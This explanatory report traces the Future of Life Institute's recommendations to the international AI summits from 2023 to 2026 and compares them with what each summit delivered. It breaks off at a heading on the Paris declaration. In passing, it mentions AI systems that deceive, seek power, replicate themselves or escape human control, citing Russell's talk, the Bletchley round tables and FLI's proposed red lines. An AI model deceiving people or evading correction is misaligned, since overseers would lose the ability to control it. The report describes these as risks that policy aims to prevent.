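# The Future of Life Institute at the international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

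## What are the AI summits, and who represents the Future of Life Institute at them?

The AI summits are a series of government-hosted international meetings on artificial intelligence. The British government convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have since hosted one each, and Geneva is to follow in 2027. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers attend, and each meeting so far has ended with a joint text for governments to endorse. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for governments to regulate AI to guard against large-scale risks, has followed the series from the start and written recommendations for all four summits. Since at least May 2024, Imane Bello's job at FLI has been to work on the summits.

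| Date | Host | Official name | Rough size and guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | About 100 people from some 30 countries: governments, AI companies, academics, civil society |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders by video link, then digital ministers in person, with industry and civil society |
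| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India (Paris) | AI Action Summit | About 1,000 people from more than 100 countries |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | Five days of plenaries, panels and exhibitions; 86 countries endorsed the declaration |

The headcounts are approximate. Britain capped Bletchley at 100 individuals, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. But the list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 governments and organisations, so either the cap was not strictly enforced or some of them shared a place. For Paris, CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants, while the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counted almost 1,000 on the first day. New Delhi was much larger. In *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026)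 expected the largest gathering of its kind ever. The number of endorsing countries comes from Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). New Delhi was also the first of the summits held outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) notes.

### How the summits work

The summits' focus changed along with their names. Bletchley was about safety, particularly the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One fear about such systems is loss of control, where an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. By Paris, CSIS wrote, the hosts wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and "action" in practice meant adopting AI. The New Delhi text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published opens with the principle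 of welfare and happiness for all.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the first summit, at Bletchley. In an early progress report, the institute said it had 23 technical researchers, planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models for harmful capabilities before their release. Other countries founded similar bodies. The British one became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris meeting.

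No treaty or charter governs the series. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), Velasco, Martinet and 28 colleagues, including Bello, called it an "improvised sequence". They urged governments to settle who hosts, runs a secretariat, gets invited and sets the agenda, and how often the summits take place. The irregular timing supports their description. FLI's *AI Safety Summits* page calls the meetings "bi-annual", but the gaps between them have been roughly six months, nine months and a year.

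The declarations are statements of intent. A government that endorses one takes on no legal duty and faces no penalty for ignoring it, and a government that dislikes the wording can decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. The promises that AI companies made at Seoul are also voluntary, and Bello (2025), in *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, described them as a non-binding minimum standard. So even when a summit adopts something FLI has asked for, a legislature or regulator still has to make it binding.

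Civil society groups attend at the host's invitation. FLI accurately calls itself a "selected" participant at Bletchley, though it was one of 46 academic and civil society bodies on the British list, which also included 27 governments, 40 companies and similar organisations, and seven multilateral institutions. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) thanked the organisers for inviting FLI again.

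An invitation to a summit does not admit a group to the leaders' sessions. The Paris programme, as Bello described it in advance, reserved the round tables on 10 February for leaders and the next day for heads of state and government, while a business event was to run in parallel across the city. There were also some 100 side events over about ten days. CSIS had the impression that everyone except industry and investors was at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit", and people discussed loss of control over AI more there than in the official sessions.

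### The institute

FLI dates from 2014. Its co-founders include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2024 FLI described itself as "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", with more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026) describes it as the world's leading independent institute in AI governance. No ranking exists that would settle either claim. FLI usually mentions the Asilomar principles and a role at the United Nations when it introduces itself to a host government, though the general public probably knows it best for an open letter.

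The principles came out of a conference that FLI organised in 2017 at Asilomar, California, where researchers and others agreed on 23 guidelines for developing AI. The list was one of the earliest of its kind.

The open letter, published in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The six months ended in September, just as FLI was publishing its proposals for Bletchley, and the institute covered both in one issue of its newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*. The summits gave FLI a second way to seek what it had failed to get by asking companies directly.

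FLI still measures events against the letter. In a summer 2026 newsletter, *What does global governance of AI look like?*, it reported that Anthropic now wanted the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international body with the authority to slow it. The letter asked for an actual pause, and wanting the option of one is much weaker.

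FLI has a role at the United Nations, but it is narrower than some of FLI's wording implies. In 2020 the UN Secretary-General issued a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The Future of Life Institute's *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022) describes FLI as "co-champion" of one item in it, recommendation 3C, on artificial intelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's *United Nations* profile specifies that FLI is the *civil society* co-champion. FLI sometimes drops the "co-", as in its February 2025 letter to the French president, which calls the institute "the civil society champion for AI". The date also varies between sources. Bello says the Secretary-General named FLI in 2021, but the disarmament summary says FLI hosted a consultation on AI and peace, as co-champion, in September 2020. The role is a credential that a host government can recognise, but it does not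 give FLI a vote or a seat at a summit, since the summits are not UN meetings.

### Who does the summit work

FLI's recommendations at the time of the Bletchley summit carried the name of Mark Brakel, its Director of Policy. Brakel had been a policy adviser to the Dutch government and a diplomat in Iraq, according to SCAI's *Mark BRAKEL* (2025), a contributor page from the Singapore Conference on AI. He explained the summit to FLI's audience in the podcast episode *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, and he kept speaking to the press about the summits after Bello took over the documents. When the companies made their promises at Seoul, he told Euronews that goodwill was not enough.

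Bello, who usually goes by Ima, is a lawyer by training. FLI's *Imane Bello (Ima)* profile lists the Paris Bar Exam Certificate, a master's degree in global governance from Sciences Po in Paris, and earlier degrees in law and in the social and political sciences from universities in France and Germany. Before FLI, she worked as a legal and policy counsel on AI, advising machine-learning companies and NGOs on compliance, risk management and human rights. Her background fits the job fairly clearly, especially after France became the next host, because summit texts are a kind of soft law and she works in both French and English.

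It is less clear when she was appointed. The earliest dated record of her in the role is the Seoul statement from May 2024, which lists her as the contact. Brakel had fronted the 2023 work, so she probably took over the summits in the six months between Bletchley and Seoul.

Bello's title has changed repeatedly. On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, she was FLI's AI Safety Summit Representative. Later that month, FLI's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* listed her as AI Safety Summit Lead. That November, *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024) listed her as AI Action Summit Lead. She signed her Paris briefing of 31 January 2025 as Head of Summits, but the final version of the recommendations, six days later, listed her as AI Action Summit Lead again. By April 2025, the Singapore conference listed her as Multilateral Engagement Lead (SCAI, *Ima BELLO*,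 2025). She had the same title in the New Delhi recommendations of February 2026 and in July 2026, when FLI's *Our people* listed her among the policy staff.

Most of these title changes don't look like promotions. "AI Action Summit Lead" uses the French name for the meeting, and the switching back and forth in early 2025 suggests that nobody at FLI treated the titles as ranks. The change to Multilateral Engagement Lead looks more substantial. It came within about ten weeks of the Paris summit, and dropping the word "summit" would fit a wider job that includes other international bodies. But the title doesn't show how many people work with her, what budget she has, or who decides what FLI asks for.

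The 2026 staff list also includes a UN Engagement Lead, Ann Deer, a Korea Representative, Scott Choi, and a Multilateral Governance Lead, José Jaime Villalobos. Villalobos is an international lawyer who works on a new international regime for AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *José Jaime Villalobos* profile. It isn't obvious from their titles how he and Bello divide the work. Brakel, now Global Director of Policy, is still on the list.

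*FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) includes a covering letter to President Emmanuel Macron and his special envoy Anne Bouverot, signed by FLI's leaders, Aguirre as Executive Director and Tegmark as President. By mid-2026 Aguirre was President and CEO, and Tegmark was Founder and Chair. They had not exactly swapped jobs, as people sometimes say, because Tegmark did not become executive director. "FLI's President" therefore refers to Tegmark in coverage of the Seoul and Paris summits, and to Aguirre by the summer of 2026.

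FLI's leaders have also attended in person. Tegmark went to Seoul with Bello and gave interviews there. In New Delhi, Tallinn spoke at a session on international coordination, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

### Between the summits

This work was busiest in the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, when much of it took place in Paris. In July 2024 Bello started the Paris AI Safety Breakfasts, morning conversations with an invited expert in front of an audience. In *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (Bello, 2024), she told the guests that she wanted experts and enthusiasts to be able to question one another openly as the summit approached. She also acknowledged that safety was only part of the French programme, which covered work, international governance and AI for the public good as well.

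Her first guest was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He spent much of his time explaining loss of control. He said the riskiest design combines long-term planning with direct access to the world through the internet, bank accounts, email and social media, because such a system could out-plan people and act on its plans. He compared the companies to someone who proposes to build a nuclear power station by piling up enriched uranium but has no idea how to stop it exploding. Bello also asked him what the best outcome of the French summit would be.

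The second guest was Charlotte Stix, a specialist in AI governance. The conversation with her, which FLI published in October 2024, covered model testing, deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and the summits.

FLI told Macron that the breakfasts were held monthly to educate the general public. A 9 a.m. gathering by sign-up in Paris reaches few people directly, and FLI gave no attendance figures, so the wider audience had to come from the recordings and the English and French transcripts. In August 2024 Chambers, an Australian engineer, sent the Russell video to a mailing list for system safety specialists, complaining that AI companies were ignoring fifty years of their profession's work (*Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, 2024). It is unknown whether any of the officials preparing the summit attended a breakfast or watched a recording.

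The symposium at Sorbonne University on 14 October 2024 was larger and more academic. It ran all afternoon in the main auditorium of the university's conference centre, after a morning tutorial for newcomers, and was free to anyone who registered. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke on the precautionary principle. Russell spoke again, as did Dan Nechita, who had led the technical negotiations on the EU's AI Act for the European Parliament.

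FLI told Macron that it had co-hosted the event. The university's announcement, the Sorbonne Center for AI's *Paris AI Safety Symposium* (2024), names Vincent Corruble, of the university's computer science laboratory, as the organiser, with support from the laboratory, the center and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. It does not list FLI as an organiser or supporter, though Bello did moderate the closing panel with Corruble, which gave FLI a visible part in the afternoon.

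Bello's newsletter was for people who wanted to follow the preparations for the Paris summit. Reletter's directory entry for the *AI Action Summit Newsletter* describes it as free, bilingual and planned for twice a month. Seven issues had appeared by March 2025. After the summit she moved on to *AI Global Governance Insights*, which covers international AI policy in general and had ten issues by June 2026, according to Reletter. FLI has since added that newsletter to the global governance section of its website. Neither newsletter has a public subscriber count. FLI claimed more than 43,000 subscribers in May 2024 for its main newsletter, which covers all of its work.

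## What did FLI ask of Bletchley and Seoul, and what did it get?

FLI wanted the Bletchley summit to start a process that would end in binding law and a new international agency. In September 2023 it sent its proposals, *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. The covering letter set out three aims: governments should agree on how severe and urgent the risks of AI are, recognise that some of these risks need a single global response, and accept that they have to intervene soon, "including hard law where appropriate".

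### The September 2023 recommendations

FLI drafted a declaration for the summit to adopt. It opened with three principles: AI risks are potentially catastrophic, governments must take the lead in reducing them, and no single country can contain them. Governments would then promise to meet again every six months, to spend more public money on safety research, and to encourage companies to share information with Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Safety Institute. A working group would design a global agency to coordinate the governance of advanced AI, advise on standards and "ensure global adherence".

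The most demanding promise was to write national AI safety strategies. These would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require independent audits before the release of any potentially dangerous system. Governments would monitor whoever held large concentrations of computing power, adapt liability law to AI, and immediately require better cybersecurity at the leading companies. They would also need protocols to stop anyone from developing, deploying or stealing dangerous systems. For models above certain capability thresholds, they would restrict open-source release, which lets anyone download and alter a model. FLI's reason was that training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but consumer hardware can be enough to retrain a finished one for cyberattacks or designing pathogens.

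FLI gave separate advice to Britain, China, the EU and the United States. It told Britain to invite all the major AI powers, including China, and to look beyond the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the US government. Companies that wanted to attend should submit their safety plans beforehand for other governments to examine. Britain should also bring forward its own AI legislation, and keep autonomous weapons off the agenda because a treaty process on them was emerging elsewhere. FLI wanted China to explain its new rules on generative AI to the other governments. It wanted the EU to explain its draft AI Act, and to stay willing to change its rules if the summit identified risks that the Act missed. The United States should hold companies to their promises and fast-track binding law. FLI also advised Washington and Beijing, in almost identical words, to talk to each other despite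 their rivalry.

The document also had a roadmap for the months after Bletchley. FLI suggested holding the next summit in May 2024 and wanted the blueprint for the agency ready by then, with Britain acting as a temporary secretariat. National governments would create AI agencies with enforcement powers and ban the deployment of any model that failed its audit. They would also map large concentrations of AI chips and require developers to report large training runs. Eventually, developers would need a license for those runs and would have to show they had taken the required precautions to get one. FLI also proposed a global database of AI incidents and asked governments to consider an international safety laboratory similar to CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

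The document ended with a list of twelve experts to consult. Two worked for AI companies, although FLI warned in its newsletter that month against letting tech companies write the legislation. Another was Aguirre, FLI's executive director, listed only with his university affiliation.

### The scorecard and the Safety Standards Policy

FLI's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), released two days before the summit, checked 17 proposals against 12 criteria, such as third-party audits, liability rules, and whether developers have to prove that their systems are safe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to its models' capabilities, met five, as did the British government's guidance for AI companies. FLI's own policy met 11, and only the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down" met all 12.

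FLI chose the criteria, so its own high mark is not evidence of quality. A proposal got a tick if it contained a requirement, even if nobody knew how to meet it. The scorecard is more useful as a record of how common FLI's demands already were, since nine of the 17 proposals, for example, called for third-party audits.

The Safety Standards Policy attaches legal duties to Anthropic's four "AI Safety Levels". Systems at level 1, such as chess programs, carry no duties. At level 2, where a model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, the developer must register it before training, and authorities in every country where people can use it must audit it before deployment.

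Level 3 covers systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and those trained with fewer if they substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some autonomy. A national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts. Before deployment, the developer must submit a numerical estimate showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised limit.

Level 4 applies to models that reach 10²⁷ operations or could enable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI defines as AI that can do every economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human expert. At this level, an international agency must approve the safety plan and later certify a formal proof that the model is controllable, secure and aligned with human values, and has a kill switch that nobody can remove.

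In 2023 nobody could produce such a proof for a large neural network. Tegmark still supported the requirement. He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had just argued in a paper that mathematical proof was the only way to guarantee safe AGI. In practice, level 4 would have banned AGI until such proofs became possible. The UN Security Council was to approve level 4 systems until the agency existed. This would have given a veto to each permanent member, including Russia, which was not represented at Bletchley.

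FLI wrote "let's not pause AI" and then asked developers to stop training ever-larger models until they met the standards. This pause had no end date, so it could have lasted much longer than the six months proposed in the open letter.

### What Bletchley delivered

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) on the first day. The table compares FLI's draft with the declaration and the summit's other results.

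| FLI's draft, September 2023 | Result, November 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI risks are potentially catastrophic | The declaration accepts a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Governments must regulate advanced AI | Countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which may differ between them |
| Risks need intensive global coordination | The declaration calls many risks "inherently international" and favours cooperation through existing bodies |
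| A summit every six months | A promise to meet again in 2024, with South Korea and France as the next hosts |
| More public money for safety research | Support for an international research network, without a sum |
| Mandatory independent audits before release | A voluntary plan for testing before and after release |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | No commitment |
| Limits on open-source release | Participants debated the risks and benefits and settled nothing |
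| Stronger cybersecurity at AI companies | A round table called it a foundational measure, but governments imposed no duty |
| New liability law | No commitment |
| A working group to design a global agency | No working group |
| Companies share information with the British taskforce | Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, and companies agreed to testing before release |

FLI got most of its first two aims and almost none of the third. The declaration fell short of the first aim by never mentioning extinction or existential risk. *On the UK Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised this omission but still counted the summit a success because two more would follow. China's signature mattered for the second aim. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) judged China's participation important but saw open questions about its cooperation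 with the United States.

China did not join the second day's testing plan. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes the plan as an understanding between ten countries, the EU and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The governments would build up their capacity to test models for risks to national security and society, and share the results where they safely could. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, found few details on how governments would get early access to the models. Nothing in the plan allowed a government to block a model that did badly in the tests, and blocking such models was the purpose of FLI's audits.

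FLI did better with one of its smaller requests, which was for governments to be able to read companies' safety policies. On 27 October, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, went further and published theirs.

The discussions went further than the texts. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the first day's round tables, records that the group on loss of control thought it might be suitable to restrict, or potentially even pause, some aspects of frontier development. The same group held that current models posed no existential risk. The round table on science wanted off switches that nobody could remove, and vendors to keep the burden of proving safety. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that several participants expected voluntary promises to need a legal footing "in due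 course". Governments left these ideas for the Korean and French summits.

The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley. The countries agreed to support a report, then called "State of the Science", on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. Robert Trager, a governance scholar on FLI's list of experts, told the University of Oxford that the report could play a role like that of the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change.

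### Whether FLI caused any of it

A result that matches one of FLI's requests does not prove that FLI influenced it, and in some cases the dates are evidence against it. Britain published its five objectives for the summit on 4 September, six days before the date on FLI's document. The objectives already included a shared understanding of frontier risks and a continuing international process.

FLI claimed some credit for the invitation to China, telling its newsletter readers that Britain had issued it "as encouraged by FLI". FLI had recommended the invitation, but Sunak had his own argument for it. In a speech in late October, *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* reports, he argued that the leading countries should attend because AI safety is an international concern. In the same speech, a week before the summit opened, he refused FLI's central request by saying that Britain would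 not rush to regulate.

FLI had suggested Bengio as a speaker on misuse. It had not asked for a scientific report, though the report was one of the summit's most durable results. The talk of irremovable off switches is closer to FLI's wording, and FLI was a participant. But the summaries do not identify the speakers, and on the scorecard six proposals besides FLI's put the burden of proof on developers.

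The evidence of influence is stronger for the pause letter than for the recommendations. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, after which voters told pollsters they were worried and regulators hurried to finish their rules. But GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning about extinction, so the effects of the three are hard to separate.

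There is little record of what FLI said about the outcome at the time. Meetup's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* lists Tegmark and Brakel on the programme of a public side event in Bletchley. FLI's November newsletter, *Save the EU AI Act* (2023), noted that the Guardian, the Washington Post and Axios had quoted Tegmark on the summit, but did not assess the results. The newsletter's lead story covered a dispute in Brussels over an attempt by France, Germany and Italy to exempt the most powerful models from the AI Act.

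### Seoul

By May 2024 FLI was asking for less. Bello's Seoul statement omitted earlier requests for licences, limits on open-source release and the monitoring of computing clusters. She asked for "credible external evaluations" instead of mandatory audits. She still wanted binding guardrails compatible across countries, and an international agency remained the long-term aim.

Her main request was for the AI safety institutes to formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator. This was sensible at the time because several countries had institutes or were planning them, and without some coordination the institutes could easily repeat one another's tests or use methods that nobody could compare.

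Some of Bello's language resembles what governments had already agreed. At Bletchley they had recognised a role in seeing that "external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries, and FLI's version extended this to models only used there. Bello also knew the title of the safety science annex that the leaders were expected to adopt, so the texts must have been nearly finished. Overlap between them and her statement is therefore very weak evidence of influence.

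The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. In its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they expressed an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They mentioned jointly creating evaluations and data sets, which was also on FLI's list, but did not appoint a coordinator. The institutes launched their network in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair, which was part of what Bello had asked for.

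On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would count as severe. FLI had asked for shared thresholds. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. A few days earlier, Bengio's group had published an interim version of its report. FLI had not proposed the report but now wanted governments to build on it.

The best-known result of Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be intolerable and how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

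This last promise resembles FLI's Safety Standards Policy in that both would stop a model that is too dangerous. But under FLI's policy a public authority authorises the risk limit and has to be satisfied before deployment, while under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them. FLI's doubts about goodwill were reasonable. Two years later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on an FLI index in which outside reviewers graded the companies, and existential safety was the weakest category across the industry.

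### Tegmark's interview and the dispute over distraction

Tegmark was much blunter than Bello. In a Guardian interview in Seoul, he accused big technology companies of drawing attention away from the danger that AI could kill everyone, according to a summary by Times News, *Leading scientist warns big tech downplays existential threat AI* (2024). He said the broader talk of safety was delaying regulation, and compared this to how the tobacco industry held off strict rules for decades after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer.

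He also compared the state of AI to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, which achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. Leading physicists understood then that the biggest obstacle to a bomb was gone, and the first test followed three years later. Tegmark thought that models able to pass the Turing test, in which a judge mistakes a machine for a person in conversation, were the same kind of warning about AI that people could lose control of. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because no theory connects convincing conversation to loss of control the way physicists' theory in 1942 connected the reactor to the bomb.

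The agenda had broadened by Seoul, where ministers put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety in their text. Industry may have been responsible, but many participants at Bletchley had already asked for action on discrimination, disinformation and unequal access to AI, and governments had their own economic reasons for promoting the technology.

Critics made the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction was the distraction. Just before Bletchley, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". In an interview carried by NBC Chicago, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. Peta Masters, in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023),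 worried that frontier developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak told the leaders and executives at Bletchley that they risked further entrenching a handful of companies. An academic quoted by the University of Oxford said frontier AI "should not be used as an excuse" to leave the known harms of today's systems unregulated.

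Tegmark answered in Seoul that governments can deal with both kinds of harm. He said that ignoring the larger danger because of present ones would be like ignoring climate change because a hurricane is due this year. He found the lobbying theory far-fetched, since a chief executive who wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to start by telling the public that his product might kill them. GZERO Media's *OK Doomer* had cited him after Bletchley in support of a similar view, that the two sets of concerns are not mutually exclusive.

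FLI's record mostly supports him on the first point. Its proposed programme for Bletchley began with existing harms, and the speakers it suggested were a Dutch minister and an Australian royal commissioner who could talk about welfare scandals in which simple algorithms had harmed many people. FLI's *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety* reports that in October 2023 the institute also joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for American licensing rules to cover present harms and emerging threats. But the draft declaration was almost entirely about catastrophic risk.

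His second answer is less complete. A company might well welcome regulation that its smaller rivals could not afford, and FLI's policy would have had some of that effect. The level 2 duties would have applied regardless of size, so a small developer whose model showed early signs of danger would have faced audits in every country where people could use it. Developers above level 1 would also have been liable for harm that modified versions of their models contributed to, including versions strangers built from an open-source release. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta released its leading models openly and would have been among the companies most exposed to this liability.

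## Why did FLI oppose the Paris declaration?

FLI opposed the Paris declaration because it found the text extremely vague and unambitious, especially on the risks of advanced AI. It had asked President Macron for red lines (AI capabilities or behaviours that governments would agree never to permit) and for a way to turn the companies' voluntary Seoul promises into law, but governments agreed to neither. The French hosts cared more about investment, jobs, energy and wider access to AI, and some of FLI's critics agreed with those priorities.

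### What FLI asked for

Bello published FLI's interim recommendations on 26 November 2024, about eleven weeks before the summit, and the final ones on 6 February 2025, four days before it opened. Both versions use the headings "science", "solutions" and "standards", which she took from Macron. The declaration uses the same words, but they are not a sign of FLI's influence, since Macron used them first.

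On science, FLI wanted governments to agree on how severe the risks are, especially loss of control. It suggested a session in which independent experts would discuss how likely loss of control is and how to reduce the risk. It also suggested a live demonstration of a dangerous capability, such as an AI system swaying voters, so that participants would start from the same understanding. Finally, it suggested that two safety institutes, perhaps the Japanese and the British, test the same advanced model for the same risk and present their results. If their results differed, the institutes would learn something about their testing methods as well as the model.

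The solutions heading was mostly about China. FLI argued that people around the world understood American AI research much better than Chinese research. It asked France to reserve part of the ministerial session for Chinese participants to present their research and safety practices.

FLI made its legal demands under the heading of standards. The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, and experts including Bengio were drafting a Code of Practice explaining how developers could comply. FLI wanted the code to include the Seoul commitments, which companies could drop at will. That would have tied the commitments to duties under European law. FLI also wanted France to win the companies' support for the code and to persuade countries outside the EU to write the commitments into their own laws.

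The five red lines were autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. FLI said that leading experts from China and the West were already close to agreement on them, but it did not define the five terms or propose anyone to check for violations. These omissions would have been a problem for deception in particular. Transformer's *Leaked*, an article about the summit text, pointed to mounting evidence of deceptive behaviour in existing AI systems, so a literal ban might have covered models already on the market.

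FLI's other requests were easier to meet. It asked France to collect the companies' safety frameworks well before the summit and publish them, to persuade leading companies to accept independent verification, and to name the next hosts. It suggested Singapore as a relatively neutral host. It also supported an independent foundation with a fund for small AI models that serve specific public purposes.

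The final version was mostly the same. Bello added a paragraph on the International AI Safety Report, which had come out in January, and mentioned new Chinese models as a sign of China's growing capabilities. She also added requests for governments to hold the summits at regular intervals, because companies were developing new systems faster, and to consider splitting them into two tracks. One track would deal with the governance of general-purpose AI, mainly among the countries with critical AI capabilities and the large companies based there. The other would explore wider opportunities for the public interest. Her source for this was the paper on the future of the summits that she had written with Velasco, Martinet and others. FLI had probably begun to doubt that a summit as broad as the French one could deal properly with frontier AI.

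### The days before the opening

On Sunday 9 February, a platform called Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP) launched in Paris with FLI's backing. It is meant to map the main AI risks and the solutions that people are developing for them. Its coordinator, Cyrus Hodes, said his team had identified around 300 tools and technologies, according to an AFP report in The News International (2025). The results were to go to the OECD and members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of almost 30 countries. It is unclear whether FLI's backing included money. The project was close to what FLI wanted under its science heading, and it did not need a place on the official programme.

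Tegmark appealed to France in the same report, calling the country a "wonderful champion of international collaboration" and the summit a fork in the road. He wanted AI to be treated like other industries, and gave the example that anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor outside Paris has to show government-appointed experts that it is safe and will stay under control. This went well beyond Bello's document, which asked companies to commit to outside verification but did not ask governments to approve each system in advance.

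He had made a broader argument a few days earlier at a conference on safe and ethical AI. According to Knott's summary in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, he argued that people can have the useful applications of AI without building AGI, and that a race to AGI between the United States and China would be suicidal for both. He concluded that it was in each country's own interest to regulate against AGI at home first and then cooperate internationally.

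By then the declaration was almost finished. The final text is nearly identical to a draft dated 30 January that Transformer had obtained. The drafters later added the founding members of a new AI platform and a note that the statement covers only civil uses of AI. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the member states voted unanimously to endorse the statement, completing the vote on the evening of 6 February, the same day FLI published its final recommendations. The 27 EU members made up almost half of the countries that eventually signed, so the recommendations came too late to have much chance of changing the text.

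### What Paris delivered

The hosts were open about their priorities. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, said before the summit that she did not want to talk only about risks. At the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented plans worth €200 billion for Europe.

Safety got much less attention. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that hastily organised events in hotels around the city covered companies' safety frameworks and emerging security threats. The discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

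FLI did get something close to a few of its smaller requests. Many of the companies published their safety frameworks, though CSIS noted that none presented them at the summit. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, but pointed out that Mistral, France's leading developer, had promised one at Seoul and not produced it. A new Chinese AI safety body held a side event and invited Tegmark, who argued for cooperation between China and the United States. FLI had wanted this kind of exchange in the ministerial session. France also launched a foundation, Current AI, with initial funding of $400 million. On 31 January, Bello had listed a planned foundation among the expected results, so FLI may only have been supporting an existing French plan.

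The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, and good effects on jobs. Its most concrete results are a platform for public interest AI, which nine countries founded, and an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. A network of observatories on AI and work is also planned.

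The declaration gave safety some attention. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. In diplomatic language, according to eTrade for all, "noting" something falls just short of ignoring it. The declaration does not mention loss of control, the International AI Safety Report, or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers at Seoul had hoped would be proposed before Paris.

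Published counts of the signatories range from 57 to 61, partly because some counts include organisations. The official list has 58 numbered entries for states, but Estonia appears twice, so 57 states signed. Fifteen organisations also signed, including the United Nations, the European Commission and the AI company Hugging Face. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed, including China and India. The United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines did not.

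### FLI's call not to sign

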